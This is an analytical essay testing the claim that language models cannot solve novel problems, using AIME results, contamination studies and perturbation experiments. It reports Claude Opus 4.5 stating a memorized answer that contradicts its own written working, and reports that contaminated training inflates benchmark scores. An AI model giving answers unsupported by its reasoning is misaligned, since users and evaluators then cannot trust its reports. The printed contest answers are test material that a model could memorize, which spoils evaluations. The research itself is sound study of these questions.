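# Olympiad and Research Mathematics as Tests of the Claim That AI Cannot Handle Novel Problems

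## What skeptics claim and how a mathematics problem can test it

Language models, the computer programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Since they came into wide use, some computer scientists, linguists and psychologists have argued that they only repeat or rearrange what people have already written, and that they fail on new problems. Mathematics is unusually well suited to testing this claim. The organizers of contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly world championship for school students, write new problems and reveal them on a known date. Research mathematicians keep lists of unanswered questions. In both cases, other people or a computer can check a proposed solution.

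The claim has several versions, some stronger than others, and people on both sides of the argument switch between them. A correct answer to a new contest problem is evidence against the view that models copy stored answers, but it is little evidence against the view that a model will never invent a new branch of mathematics.

### How a model learns, and what it may have seen

Training starts with a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. As Marcus (2018) explains in *Deep Learning*, an algorithm adjusts the connections, example by example, until a given input tends to produce the desired output. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the desired output is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Engineers repeat this process over trillions of words. The result is a very long list of numbers, the strengths of the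 connections, with no searchable file of sentences. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and to answer in ways that people prefer.

It is hard to tell whether a model has already seen a test problem. A problem is contaminated if the problem itself, its solution or a close copy was in the model's training data, or if the model can look it up. Testers usually try to avoid this by choosing problems that first appeared after the training cutoff, the date after which no text entered the training data. The model cannot have trained on those problems, but it may have trained on a close copy if a problem's author unknowingly reused an old idea. A model with access to a search engine can also find recently posted solutions.

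Since late 2024, most of the argument has concerned reasoning models. These are language models trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out their working at length before they answer. This working is called the reasoning trace. *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes the training. The model receives a problem and writes a trace, then an answer. A program checks the answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts that end correctly more likely. Nothing checks the trace itself, and researchers disagree about whether traces count as reasoning. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) warns against reading meaning into them, while *KisMATH* (Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2025) found that the expressions in them causally contribute to the answers.

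A reasoning model first trains on human text, then practises on huge numbers of synthetic problems and learns from its own successful attempts. This matters for the skeptics' claim because it is no longer accurate to say that the model "only saw what people wrote" in training.

Many of the strongest results also come from a model inside a scaffold, which is software that has the model make many attempts, criticizes them or has the model do so, and chooses among them. The simplest scaffold collects many answers and takes the most common one. More elaborate ones send each attempt to an outside checker and return the errors to the model. In mathematics, that checker can be Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the report on a competition in abstract puzzles, calls such feedback loops the defining theme of its year. A score therefore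 reflects the model and scaffold together, so a skeptic can be right about the model alone even when wrong about the combination. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) treats the model, search procedure, selection rule, evaluator and computing budget as one system.

### Four versions of the claim

Take the old classroom exercise of adding the whole numbers from 1 to 100.

The strongest version of the claim is that the model relies on **verbatim recall**, reproducing a stored solution. On this view, it answers 5,050 for the sum from 1 to 100 because that answer appears on thousands of web pages, and it can give the sum from 1 to 250 only if someone wrote that answer down too.

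Under **template retrieval**, the model retrieves a stored method for a known type of problem and fills in the details. To add the whole numbers from 1 to 250, for example, it pairs the first number with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on. This gives 125 pairs that each add up to 251, for a total of 31,375. The method was in its training data, though this particular sum may not have been.

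On the **recombination** view, the model can do more. It can join known methods in new ways, but it cannot supply a step for which no method exists. It might solve a problem that needs the pairing trick at one step and a divisibility argument at the next, even if no textbook puts the two together.

Skeptics who hold the weakest version of the claim accept all of this, and perhaps that AI can take an occasional original step. They deny only that it can produce **conceptual novelty**, meaning a new definition, method or theory that others can use. The standard example is the idea of a group, which explained why no general formula solves equations of the fifth degree and later proved useful almost everywhere else in mathematics.

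Anyone who holds a stronger version of the claim must also accept the weaker ones, since a program that can only copy solutions cannot found a theory. Evidence against a weaker version also counts against the stronger ones. Refuting template retrieval therefore refutes verbatim recall too, but refuting verbatim recall does not refute the other three versions. A skeptic who retreats one version at a time is not necessarily arguing unfairly, as long as they admit that their position has changed.

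### What the skeptics themselves wrote

The best-known phrase comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". The paper argues that because a model trains only on the form of language, readers supply whatever meaning they find in its output. Readers often take the phrase to mean verbatim recall, but the text doesn't quite support that, since stitching pieces together is already a kind of combination. The paper treats copying as a separate risk, because other researchers had extracted personal details from a model's training data.

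No contest score can settle whether a program means anything by its answers, but a later remark by the linguist Emily Bender is easier to test. The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'* reports that she said in a November 2024 lecture that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". Taken literally, this means that a program would correctly answer a problem with a thousand possible answers about once in a thousand tries. Bender may have meant only that nothing in the process aims at truth, in which case a score can't test her claim either.

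Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, makes a more specific claim. He describes what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval", first in a 2023 column in Communications of the ACM and again in a revised version, *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024). A database looks up an exact record, whereas a language model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word. He concludes that models have "almost as much trouble strictly memorizing as we do", so his position amounts to saying that they retrieve templates rather than verbatim text. He compares this to job interviews. The first candidate asked why manhole covers are round may have had to think. Once the question appeared in interview books, a good answer showed mostly that the candidate had read them.

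Kambhampati's group also tested this claim with Blocksworld, a family of puzzles about stacking blocks in a required order. The researchers replaced the names of the actions and objects with unrelated words but kept the logic the same, so a program working from the stated rules would do just as well. This is a perturbation test, an experiment that changes a known problem so that a memorized answer or method no longer works. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, report that GPT-4, given no worked example, solved 210 of 600 ordinary puzzles and 1 of the 600 renamed ones. When the question explained how to translate the new words back into ordinary terms, GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the renamed puzzles. A conventional planning program solved every puzzle in both versions.

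The same paper contains Kambhampati's exception. OpenAI had released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, a week earlier. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary puzzles and 52.8% of the renamed ones. In case the renamed set had leaked into the training data, the researchers made a new one out of random strings, and o1-preview still solved 37.3%, where earlier models had scored zero. They called the earlier models "approximate retrievers" and o1 an "approximate reasoner". Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, saw the same pattern on delivery-planning puzzles, with 94% solved before renaming and 52% after. Neither template retrieval nor true planning explains these results well, because retrieval should score near zero on random strings and a program that truly plans from the rules should do as well after renaming as before. Even on ordinary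 puzzles, o1-preview solved under 24% of those that needed at least 20 steps.

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles and co-founded the prize attached to them, changed his view in a similar way in the same months. Each puzzle shows a few grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply that rule to another grid. The puzzles are meant to be impossible to solve from stored knowledge alone. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet described a language model as a kind of template retriever, a store of small programs that works by "memorize, fetch, apply" and "cannot adapt to novelty". GPT-4o had scored 5%, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times the computing power. Chollet concluded that o3 had overcome the limitation because it could recombine what it knew while working on a problem.

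This can be discounted somewhat, because OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on most of the public practice puzzles, and Chollet acknowledged that he was guessing when he described it as searching through possible chains of steps. A few weeks later, in a remark Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog, Chollet narrowed his conclusion, saying that passing the test shows something that "isn't pure memorized skill" but tells us little about how intelligent the system is. Still, from December 2024 on, Chollet claimed at most that reasoning models were limited to recombination.

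Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has made no such exception. The argument dates from 1998, when Marcus trained small networks to return whatever number they received. The training examples were even numbers in binary notation, which all end in 0. As Marcus recalled in an interview with Communications of the ACM, the networks handled some even numbers that were not in the training examples but failed on odd numbers. The distinction between interpolation, which fills in between known examples, and extrapolation, which goes beyond them, comes from this result. In June 2025 Marcus applied the argument to reasoning models too, in *A knockout blow for LLMs?*, after researchers at Apple found that such models failed on larger versions of classic puzzles.

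*Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) replies to Marcus by arguing that the even-and-odd task is surprisingly easy for a model whose form links distant regions of the input. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, challenge the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation. On the usual definition, if the training examples are points in space, a new case is interpolation when it falls inside a skin stretched tightly around them and extrapolation when it falls outside. They show that with more than a hundred dimensions, a new case almost never falls inside. On that definition, nearly all ordinary successful predictions are extrapolation, and Marcus's claim is false.

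Marcus can answer that his claim depends on some looser kind of distance, not on the definition. That seems fair, but in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he writes that the methods fail on things "far enough from the space of trained examples" and gives no scale for measuring "far enough". Without a scale, anyone can wait to see whether a problem is solved, then call it near if it was and far if it wasn't.

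### What each version predicts

None of these writers set out predictions for mathematics problems in this form. The entries below follow from the definitions.

| Version | New contest problem | Altered old problem | Unpublished problem | Open problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | Fails, apart from lucky guesses | Gives the old answer to the new question | Fails, apart from lucky guesses | Fails; any "solution" turns out to exist already in print |
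| Template retrieval | Solves familiar types, fails the unusual ones | Copes with new numbers or names, fails when the change breaks the usual method | Does well only where a standard method applies | Fails, except where a routine method works and nobody had tried it |
| Recombination | Solves most, including hard ones | Solves most, even when the usual method no longer works | Solves those that known methods can reach | Solves some, always by joining methods already in the literature |
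| No conceptual novelty | No limit | No limit | No limit | May solve even famous ones, but leaves no new idea that others take up |

An open problem here is a question with no known solution in the published literature. Problems in the first three columns can refute verbatim recall and provide some evidence against template retrieval. They provide almost no evidence against recombination, because contest setters make sure that known methods suffice. Only open problems can provide strong evidence against recombination, and someone must then read the proof and judge whether all its parts were already in the literature. Even a proof of a famous conjecture cannot by itself refute the weakest version of the skeptics' claim. Other mathematicians must also take an idea from the proof and use it, which may take years.

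A failure in the column for altered problems can mean that the model relied on a template that no longer fits, or that the alteration made the problem harder. Renaming the blocks does not make the problem harder for a conventional planner, which treats all names alike, but a change in difficulty is harder to rule out for most alterations to a mathematics problem.

### When a result counts as evidence

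A result counts against a claim only if the claim made that result unlikely, and less likely than the rival view did. The likelihood ratio measures by how much:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance of the result if the rival is true)

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a model only recalls solutions verbatim or that it can really solve problems at a certain level. The model then solves a problem that first appeared after its training cutoff. Say, to use invented numbers, that the chance of this was 2% if the model only recalls solutions, by a lucky guess, and 60% if it can really solve problems at that level. Because 60% is 30 times 2%, the odds are now 30 to 1 against verbatim recall.

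If the same problem had been on the web for ten years, verbatim recall might have given a 90% chance of success. The ratio would then be 0.90 ÷ 0.60, and a correct answer would slightly favour the skeptic.

The same calculation can account for contamination. If there is a 5% chance that a close copy of the new problem was in the training data, the chance of success under verbatim recall rises from 2% to about 6.4% (0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02), and the odds against verbatim recall fall from 30 to 1 to roughly 9 to 1. Even a small chance of leakage therefore removes most of the evidential force of a single result. Solving more problems strengthens the evidence, but the odds for each problem can't simply be multiplied together, because whatever leaked one problem from a contest may have leaked the others.

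If the skeptic's claim is template retrieval and the new problem is of a familiar type, success might have a 50% chance under that claim and a 60% chance under the rival's, so a solved problem barely changes the odds. I suspect much of the disagreement over contest results arises because one side is correctly counting a solved problem as 30 to 1 evidence against one version of the skeptic's claim, while the other is correctly counting it as almost no evidence against a different version.

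Failing the new problem is also evidence, but weaker evidence than solving it, because capable solvers also fail hard problems quite often. With the first set of numbers, a failure multiplies the odds in favour of verbatim recall by 0.98 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.5.

The arithmetic also shows the problem with a claim that can be adjusted to fit any result. If a skeptic explains every success by saying that the problem must have resembled something in the training data, the claim never gave success a low probability. Success then cannot count against the claim, nor can failure count in its favour.

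### Why mathematics, and where it falls short

Few other subjects let anyone fix these probabilities in advance. Researchers can compare a contest's date with a model's training cutoff. People who build a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, can keep its problems off the web. For an open problem, specialists can say with some confidence that no solution was in print, though they sometimes overlook an old paper.

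The other advantage of mathematics problems is that solutions can be checked. On a final-answer problem, graders check only a number or expression, which is quick and leaves no room for lenient grading, but a model can reach the right answer through a bad argument or a good guess. On a proof problem, they read the complete written argument. Once a proof is written in Lean's language, Lean checks the steps, and people need to confirm only that the formal statement matches the meaning of the original question. Kambhampati contrasts this with essay writing, where no sound checker exists and people can easily mistake a fluent critic for a competent one.

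The same advantage limits what the test can show. Reasoning models learn from answers that a program can check, and mathematics has an almost endless supply of those. It may therefore be the subject in which they do best, and success there does not automatically carry over to law, medicine or running a company. Checking matters for the scaffolds too. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position: LLMs Can't Plan*, allowed that a model that cannot plan alone can still usefully supply guesses to a reliable outside checker. A proof found by filtering thousands of attempts through Lean is compatible with that view of the model alone, even if it refutes the claim about the whole system.

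Finally, newness is a matter of degree. A contest problem can be newly worded but solvable by an old method, or it can need a new method and still resemble an exercise that many students have done. The result of Balestriero and colleagues means that geometry, at least in its simplest form, cannot measure how new a problem is. We can still compare kinds of problem, from contest questions with single-number answers to questions that had stumped specialists for decades.

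## Newly held contests with numerical answers, from AIME 2024 to AIME 2026

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a yearly contest for strong high-school students in the United States, who qualify through an easier contest. Each paper has 15 problems and lasts three hours, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *AIME 2026*. The Mathematical Association of America sets two papers a year, AIME I and AIME II, with 30 new problems in total. It held the 2025 papers on 6 and 12 February, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents that uses them as a test. Vals AI's *AIME* (2026), the results page of a model-testing company, puts the median human score at 4 to 6 problems out of 15.

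The first problem of 2025, for example, asks for the sum of all number bases b above 9 in which the number written "17" divides the number written "97". In base b these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, the first divides the second exactly when b + 7 divides 56. That leaves b = 21 and b = 49, so the answer is 70. This is the easiest problem on the paper, and most entrants fail to solve the last few. A blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, so luck can't explain even three correct answers out of 30.

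### The rise in scores

The table gives results from two testers. Vals AI ran each model eight times on both the 2024 and 2025 problems and averaged all the results. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) ran each model four times on the 2025 problems alone.

| Model | Released before AIME 2025 | 2024 and 2025 problems, Vals AI | 2025 problems, Balunovic and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
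| GPT-4o | Yes | 14.0% | 11.7% |
| o1 | Yes | 71.5% | 81.7% |
| o3-mini | Yes | 86.5% | 86.7% |
| o3 | No | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| GPT-5 | No | 93.4% | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | No | 98.1% | – |

The largest jump in scores is between GPT-4o and o1, the first reasoning model in the table. By April 2026 the top scores were so close to full marks that Vals AI had stopped running the exam on new models.

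*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later paper from the MathArena project, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% on the 2026 problems, or about 29 out of 30. The *AIME 2026* page on LLM Reference, a site that collects scores from elsewhere, lists 35 models with scores from 29.3% to 99.2%, but it doesn't record how the top model was tested.

### Testing a model on a contest that is only days old

To avoid contamination, MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and the Sofia institute INSAIT, runs models on a contest within hours of it taking place, or a few days at most. Its public leaderboard flags every model released after the contest.

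By the time of the 2025 paper, the project had tested over 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions. Of these problems, 130 came from four contests with final answers: AIME, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), and tournaments at Brown and Carnegie Mellon universities. Each model attempts each problem four times, and its score is the share of correct attempts, with no voting among them. A program extracts the answer and compares it with the official one, a language model checks the comparison, and a person reviews any disagreement. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathArena* lists a later, much larger collection of 1,734 items and 104 "subjects", apparently models.

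Balunovic and colleagues also compared the models with the top 1% of human entrants, who scored 84.4% on AIME and 66.8% on HMMT. GPT-5 scored higher on both, with 95.0% and 88.3%, but OpenAI released it half a year after the contests. On AIME, o1 and o3-mini scored 81.7% and 86.7%, about level with the top 1%. These lower scores are better evidence against the skeptics, because both models were already public when students sat the exam.

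Thirty problems can't support a more precise conclusion than "about level." The paper gives o1 a margin of error of 6.9 points, which treats its 120 attempts (four at each of 30 problems) as independent. But attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. If they always did, the margin for predicting o1's score on a similar exam would be nearly 14 points. The 70-point gap between o1 and GPT-4o is far larger than either margin.

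### Comparing new exams with old ones

New contests can also help show whether a model has memorized older ones, which is possible if it scores much better on last year's exam than on this year's. Mahdavi et al. (2025), in *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, tested models on timestamped problems from an online forum. The models did markedly worse on newer problems, which suggested to the researchers that success on older ones was due partly to exposure in training.

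One year's exam may be harder than another's, so Balunovic and colleagues used human results to correct for difficulty. If the top 1% of entrants scored, say, five points lower in 2025 than in 2024, then a model with no memory of either exam should also score about five points lower. Most models exceeded the AIME 2024 score predicted by this correction by 10–20%, and QwQ-Preview-32B exceeded it by nearly 60%. They concluded that AIME 2024 had leaked into the training data of most leading models.

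That correction assumes that whatever makes a problem harder for people makes it equally harder for a model, but there is reason to doubt this. In *AI did well on the 2025 AIME*, a blog post that goes through AIME I problem by problem, lemmata (2025) points to an equation whose two families of solutions share the point (0, 0). Many students counted that point twice and answered 118 instead of 117, but the models did not. In a geometry problem, a good student sees that certain pieces have equal areas, whereas the models calculate everything with coordinates.

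A general mismatch between what humans and machines find difficult should show up in every contest. But Balunovic and colleagues found a much smaller discrepancy on HMMT, which is less famous and so less likely to be in training sets. This favours leakage as the explanation for the larger discrepancy on AIME 2024. The blog post described the 2025 results as in line with those of 2024, but it covered only the best models and a single paper of 15 problems, too few to reveal an excess of 10–20%.

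### A drop from 58.5% to 36.7%

In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early-Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) tested one small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on AIME problems from before and after its training cutoff, which they give as July 2024. The model solved 117 of 200 problems (58.5%) drawn at random from the 1983 to 2024 exams, and 11 of the 30 problems (36.7%) from 2025.

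Some of that 21.8-point gap could be luck. When a model solves a proportion p of n problems, the standard error, a measure of how far the score would typically wander by chance, is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n):

- old exams: √(0.585 × 0.415 ÷ 200) = 3.5 points
- 2025 exam: √(0.367 × 0.633 ÷ 30) = 8.8 points
- the gap between them: √(3.5² + 8.8²) = 9.5 points

The gap is therefore 2.3 standard errors. If the model were equally good at both sets, chance would produce a gap this large two or three times in a hundred. The drop is probably real, but the 95% range for its size is about 3 to 40 points, mostly because there are only 30 new problems.

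Even if the drop from 58.5% on the old exams to 36.7% on the 2025 problems is real, the two percentages don't show whether the model remembered old answers or the new problems were harder. If the 2025 problems were no harder and the model would solve 36.7% of either set without memory, it would have to remember the answers to about 34% of the old problems to reach 58.5%, since 0.367 + 0.34 × 0.633 is roughly 0.585. But the model could also have scored this way without remembering anything. On the last five problems of the old papers, usually the hardest, it solved 18 of 59, or 31%. If the 2025 problems were on average nearly as hard for it as those, it would score 36.7% on them.

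Oladri and colleagues favour difficulty as the explanation for the model's lower score on the new problems, because of how it failed. The model writes its working until it stops by itself or reaches a limit of 10,000 tokens. It stopped by itself on 62.0% of the old problems but only 36.7% of the new ones. When it stopped by itself, it was right 90.3% of the time on the old problems and all 11 times on the new. In their view, the model reasoned as well on the new problems but more often failed to finish.

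The researchers think memory explains a small part of the drop. On the old exams, 6.6% of the unfinished attempts still gave the right answer, which they attribute to partly remembered answers, while none of the 19 unfinished attempts on the 2025 exam did. Those correct answers amount to five problems in 200, so they would account for 2.5 points of the drop. The difference between the exams is weak evidence of memory, because a true rate of 6.6% would produce no correct answers in 19 attempts about a quarter of the time.

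Their explanation doesn't rule out memorization, though. A model that has partly memorized a solution is more likely to finish it, which could also have raised the finishing rate on the old exams. The experiment also tested only one small model, set to always pick the most likely next token. DeepSeek advises against this setting because it can cause repetition, which may have left more attempts unfinished. Experiments that alter or truncate old problems separate memorization from difficulty more directly.

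### Near copies that were online before the exam

Testing on the day of a contest does not help if a problem was already on the web in another form. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a machine-learning researcher, expected small models to score barely above zero on AIME I in February 2025, but some reached 25–50%. The day after the exam, he used Deep Research, OpenAI's web-searching tool, to look for similar problems. It found the first problem on the question-and-answer site Quora, already in the simplified form given above: in which bases does b + 7 divide 9b + 7?

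Balunovic and colleagues then did their own search and listed matches for eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT problem, crediting Papailiopoulos with two of the matches. They replied that most of these problems are easy and do not affect the overall results.

A rough bound supports them. On average, o1 solved 24.5 of the 30 problems. Even if it solved all eight listed problems from memory, it still solved 16.5 of the other 22, or 75%. For o3-mini, the same calculation gives 18 of 22, or 82%. Copies that nobody has found would lower these figures, but there would have to be many of them to change the conclusion.

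GPT-4o was presumably trained on many of the same forum pages, yet it solved only 3.5 of the 30 problems, fewer than the number of known near copies. Having a close match on the web is evidently not enough. A skeptic can answer that reinforcement learning taught o1 to make better use of what both models had read. That may be true, but it replaces the claim that o1 recalls answers verbatim with the claim that it retrieves solution templates, since some of the matches supply a method and no answer. The match for Problem 22, for instance, is a general question about counting sets with the same least common multiple.

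### What laboratories found in their own training data

Contamination is documented for models released after the exam. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the technical report published with the model in 2025, Anthropic tried to remove test material from the data before training. It dropped documents that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a test, and documents in which more than 40% of the 20-token sequences overlapped with a test. Reworded AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by other models still got through.

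The card's example is the same Problem 22, which asks for the probability that a random subset of the 15 divisors of 2025 has a least common multiple of 2025. Of the 32,768 possible subsets, 27,904 qualify, which gives 109/128 in lowest terms. The required answer is the sum of the numerator and denominator, 237. Claude reached 27,904 correctly, then wrongly subtracted one for the empty set. Its last line adds 27,903 to 32,768, which makes 60,671, but gives the result as 237. Anthropic takes this as a sign of memorization, and it is hard to see where else the number came from.

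Claude Opus 4.6 later scored 99.79% on AIME 2025, but Anthropic warns in the model's system card (2026) that contamination may have inflated the score. Scores from models released a year after an exam are poor evidence of how well AI handles new problems. The warning does not apply to o1's result from February 2025, because the solutions that leaked into Claude's training data did not exist when OpenAI trained o1.

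AIME 2026 is an intermediate case for GPT-5.5. OpenAI published its report on the model in April 2026, two months after the contest, so the release date alone doesn't rule out that some of the problems were in its training data. But solutions had much less time to spread than in the case of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Right answers without a valid argument

Problem 14, the hardest geometry problem on the 2025 AIME I, asks for the smallest possible value of a sum of distances. The model o1 gave the correct answer in one of its four attempts, but lemmata found the reasoning behind it completely wrong.

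Informed guesses matter more here than blind luck. A model may spot a pattern in small cases and assume that it continues, or assume that the most symmetrical arrangement gives the minimum. If correct, such a guess earns full marks on AIME but would earn few from someone grading a proof, so these scores overstate how often models can justify their answers. But an informed guess about a new problem still requires work on that problem, so the scores do not overstate how often models go beyond stored answers.

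### Which versions of the claim survive

Verbatim recall does not explain the results of reasoning models. If o1 could only recall answers, it would have solved the 22 AIME 2025 problems with no known near copy only by lucky guesses, averaging about 0.02 correct answers. It solved at least 16.5 of them. Recall could explain that score only if most of the exam had undiscovered copies with the same answers. The near copies could, however, account for all 3.5 of GPT-4o's correct answers, so its AIME results are compatible with what skeptics wrote about that generation of models.

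Like other contest results, these scores are almost no evidence about recombination or conceptual novelty.

The evidence for template retrieval is mixed. According to the blog post, most of the problems need one or two fairly standard ideas and a lot of careful calculation, which fits template retrieval rather well. Where a problem had both a clever solution and a laborious one, the models chose the laborious one. The two problems that o1 and o3-mini could not solve in any valid way, 14 and 15, were the last on the paper. Balunovic and colleagues saw a similar pattern across the four contests. GPT-5 solved every algebra problem but only 81.1% of the geometry problems, where most of the models' correct solutions used brute-force coordinates.

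Some solutions look like more than filling in a template. Problem 12 asks for the area of a region defined by three inequalities and the condition x + y + z = 75. The solver has to see that the inequalities amount to −1 < x < y < z. In one attempt, o3-mini then added 1 to each variable. Without the ordering, the region becomes a triangle with corners 78 units along each axis. The six possible orderings of the variables cut that triangle into equal parts, so the area is one sixth of the triangle's, or 507√3. Each step is a known trick, but choosing these three and putting them in the right order is closer to recombination, unless the training data held a worked problem with the same sequence.

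In August 2025 the MathArena team also assembled Apex, a set of 12 problems from that year's major high-school contests that none of the leading models it tried could solve. If those models were limited to a fixed stock of templates, the stock did not cover these problems. By May 2026 the best score on Apex was 80%. Either newer models had a wider range of methods or they had seen the solutions, which by then had been public for at least nine months.

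## Experiments that alter, cut short or plant contest problems

Researchers can't tell from scores alone whether a model is using better methods or remembering solutions, so some run experiments. They hide part of a problem, rewrite it, add a known number of copies of it to the training data, or train a model on one kind of problem and test it on another.

### Hiding the end of the problem

MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from MATH, a widely used collection of American high-school contest problems. One problem in MATH-500 asks how many whole numbers n above 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. The answer is 7, because n must be a divisor of 24, and 24 has seven divisors above 1. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, only the opening words, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model wrote out the rest of the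 question word for word, worked through it and answered 7. Llama 3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, produced a different question and answered 16.

Nobody could deduce 2²⁴ from that opening, so Qwen2.5 must have stored the text. The researchers then hid the last 40% of every problem in several test sets and counted how often each model reproduced the missing text exactly.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
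|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (the contests that lead to AIME) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The mathematical version of Qwen2.5 restored the missing endings of six of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and none of the 2025 problems, which is direct evidence of the AIME 2024 leak that the MathArena team had inferred from scores. On MinervaMath, which dates from 2022, the models restored only one ending in 272. Models evidently do not memorize a problem just because it has been public for years, and the number of copies on the web probably matters more.

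Qwen2.5-Math-7B also answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems correctly after seeing only the first 60% of each, against 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench the two models answered 2.0% and 1.0% correctly. Qwen2.5 may have recalled the rest of a question and then solved it, without having stored the answer. That would explain why its answer rate on MATH-500 is almost the same as the rate at which it restored the missing text. Wu and colleagues think the training data also held worked solutions, because the answers came with coherent working and sometimes with program code that was never run. That seems likely, but the experiment shows only that the model had stored the questions.

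Failure to restore the text is weaker evidence than success, because a model may have learned a solution from a reworded copy and be unable to reproduce the official wording. The length of the hidden part also matters. When the researchers hid only the last fifth, even Llama restored three of the 30 endings from AIME 2025, presumably because many AIME problems end with a stock request to add a numerator and a denominator.

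### Rewarding wrong answers

These findings bear on a puzzle from 2025, when several groups reported that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5's mathematics even if the rewards did not track correctness. Wu and colleagues reproduced the effect with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its MATH-500 score rose noticeably when they rewarded it at random or for agreeing with the most common wrong answer. The same training did little for Llama or made it worse.

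Much of the gain came from recovering points lost to the official chat layout. The layout had lowered the model's starting score, and training mostly brought it back to what the model could already do without the layout. Wu and colleagues attribute the rest to memorization, which they say random rewards can bring out because of a safeguard in the training algorithm. The safeguard stops reinforcing or discouraging a token once its probability has moved by more than 20% from its old value. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the safeguard never stops random rewards from pushing the token up. At a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the upward and downward pushes roughly cancel. Random rewards therefore make the model more confident in the tokens it already favored, and on a memorized test those often lead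 to the right answer.

As a control, the researchers generated random arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps, which cannot have been in any training data. On the 5-step and 10-step expressions, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with correct rewards outperformed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model, so reinforcement learning can add abilities that the model did not reliably have before. The control is imperfect because long calculations with decimal answers differ from contest problems in more ways than being absent from the training data, and because the researchers had to use a graded reward instead of the usual right-or-wrong one. New contest problems would have made a closer comparison. Still, a rise in Qwen2.5's score on MATH-500 is poor evidence that a training method improves reasoning.

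### Altering the problem

Researchers can use rewritten problems to test any model that answers questions, even if its makers publish nothing about the training data. The best-known early example, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), used a program to generate variants of grade-school word problems and argued that models were matching patterns from their training data.

Changing a problem's numbers leaves the method intact, so it tests mainly for verbatim recall. For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve doctoral students took 279 of the hardest MATH problems and wrote two variants of each, changing the wording as little as possible. The original method still worked on the simple variant but not on the hard one.

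In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, and three of them, picked at random, give a talk. The chance that the three were sitting side by side is 10/120, or 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a set order, and the second speaker must have been sitting next to both the first and the third. The second speaker can be any of the ten people, with the two neighbours in either order, so 20 of the 720 ordered choices qualify and the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten failures, it treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

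| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 41.9% | 41.9% | 26.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |

MetaMath-13B comes close to solving problems by recall alone. Its makers trained it on material derived from MATH's practice problems. It solved 32% of the original problems taken from that practice set, but only 7% after a simple change to them. It solved 5% of the original problems taken from the test set. Simple changes did not lower the scores of the reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini.

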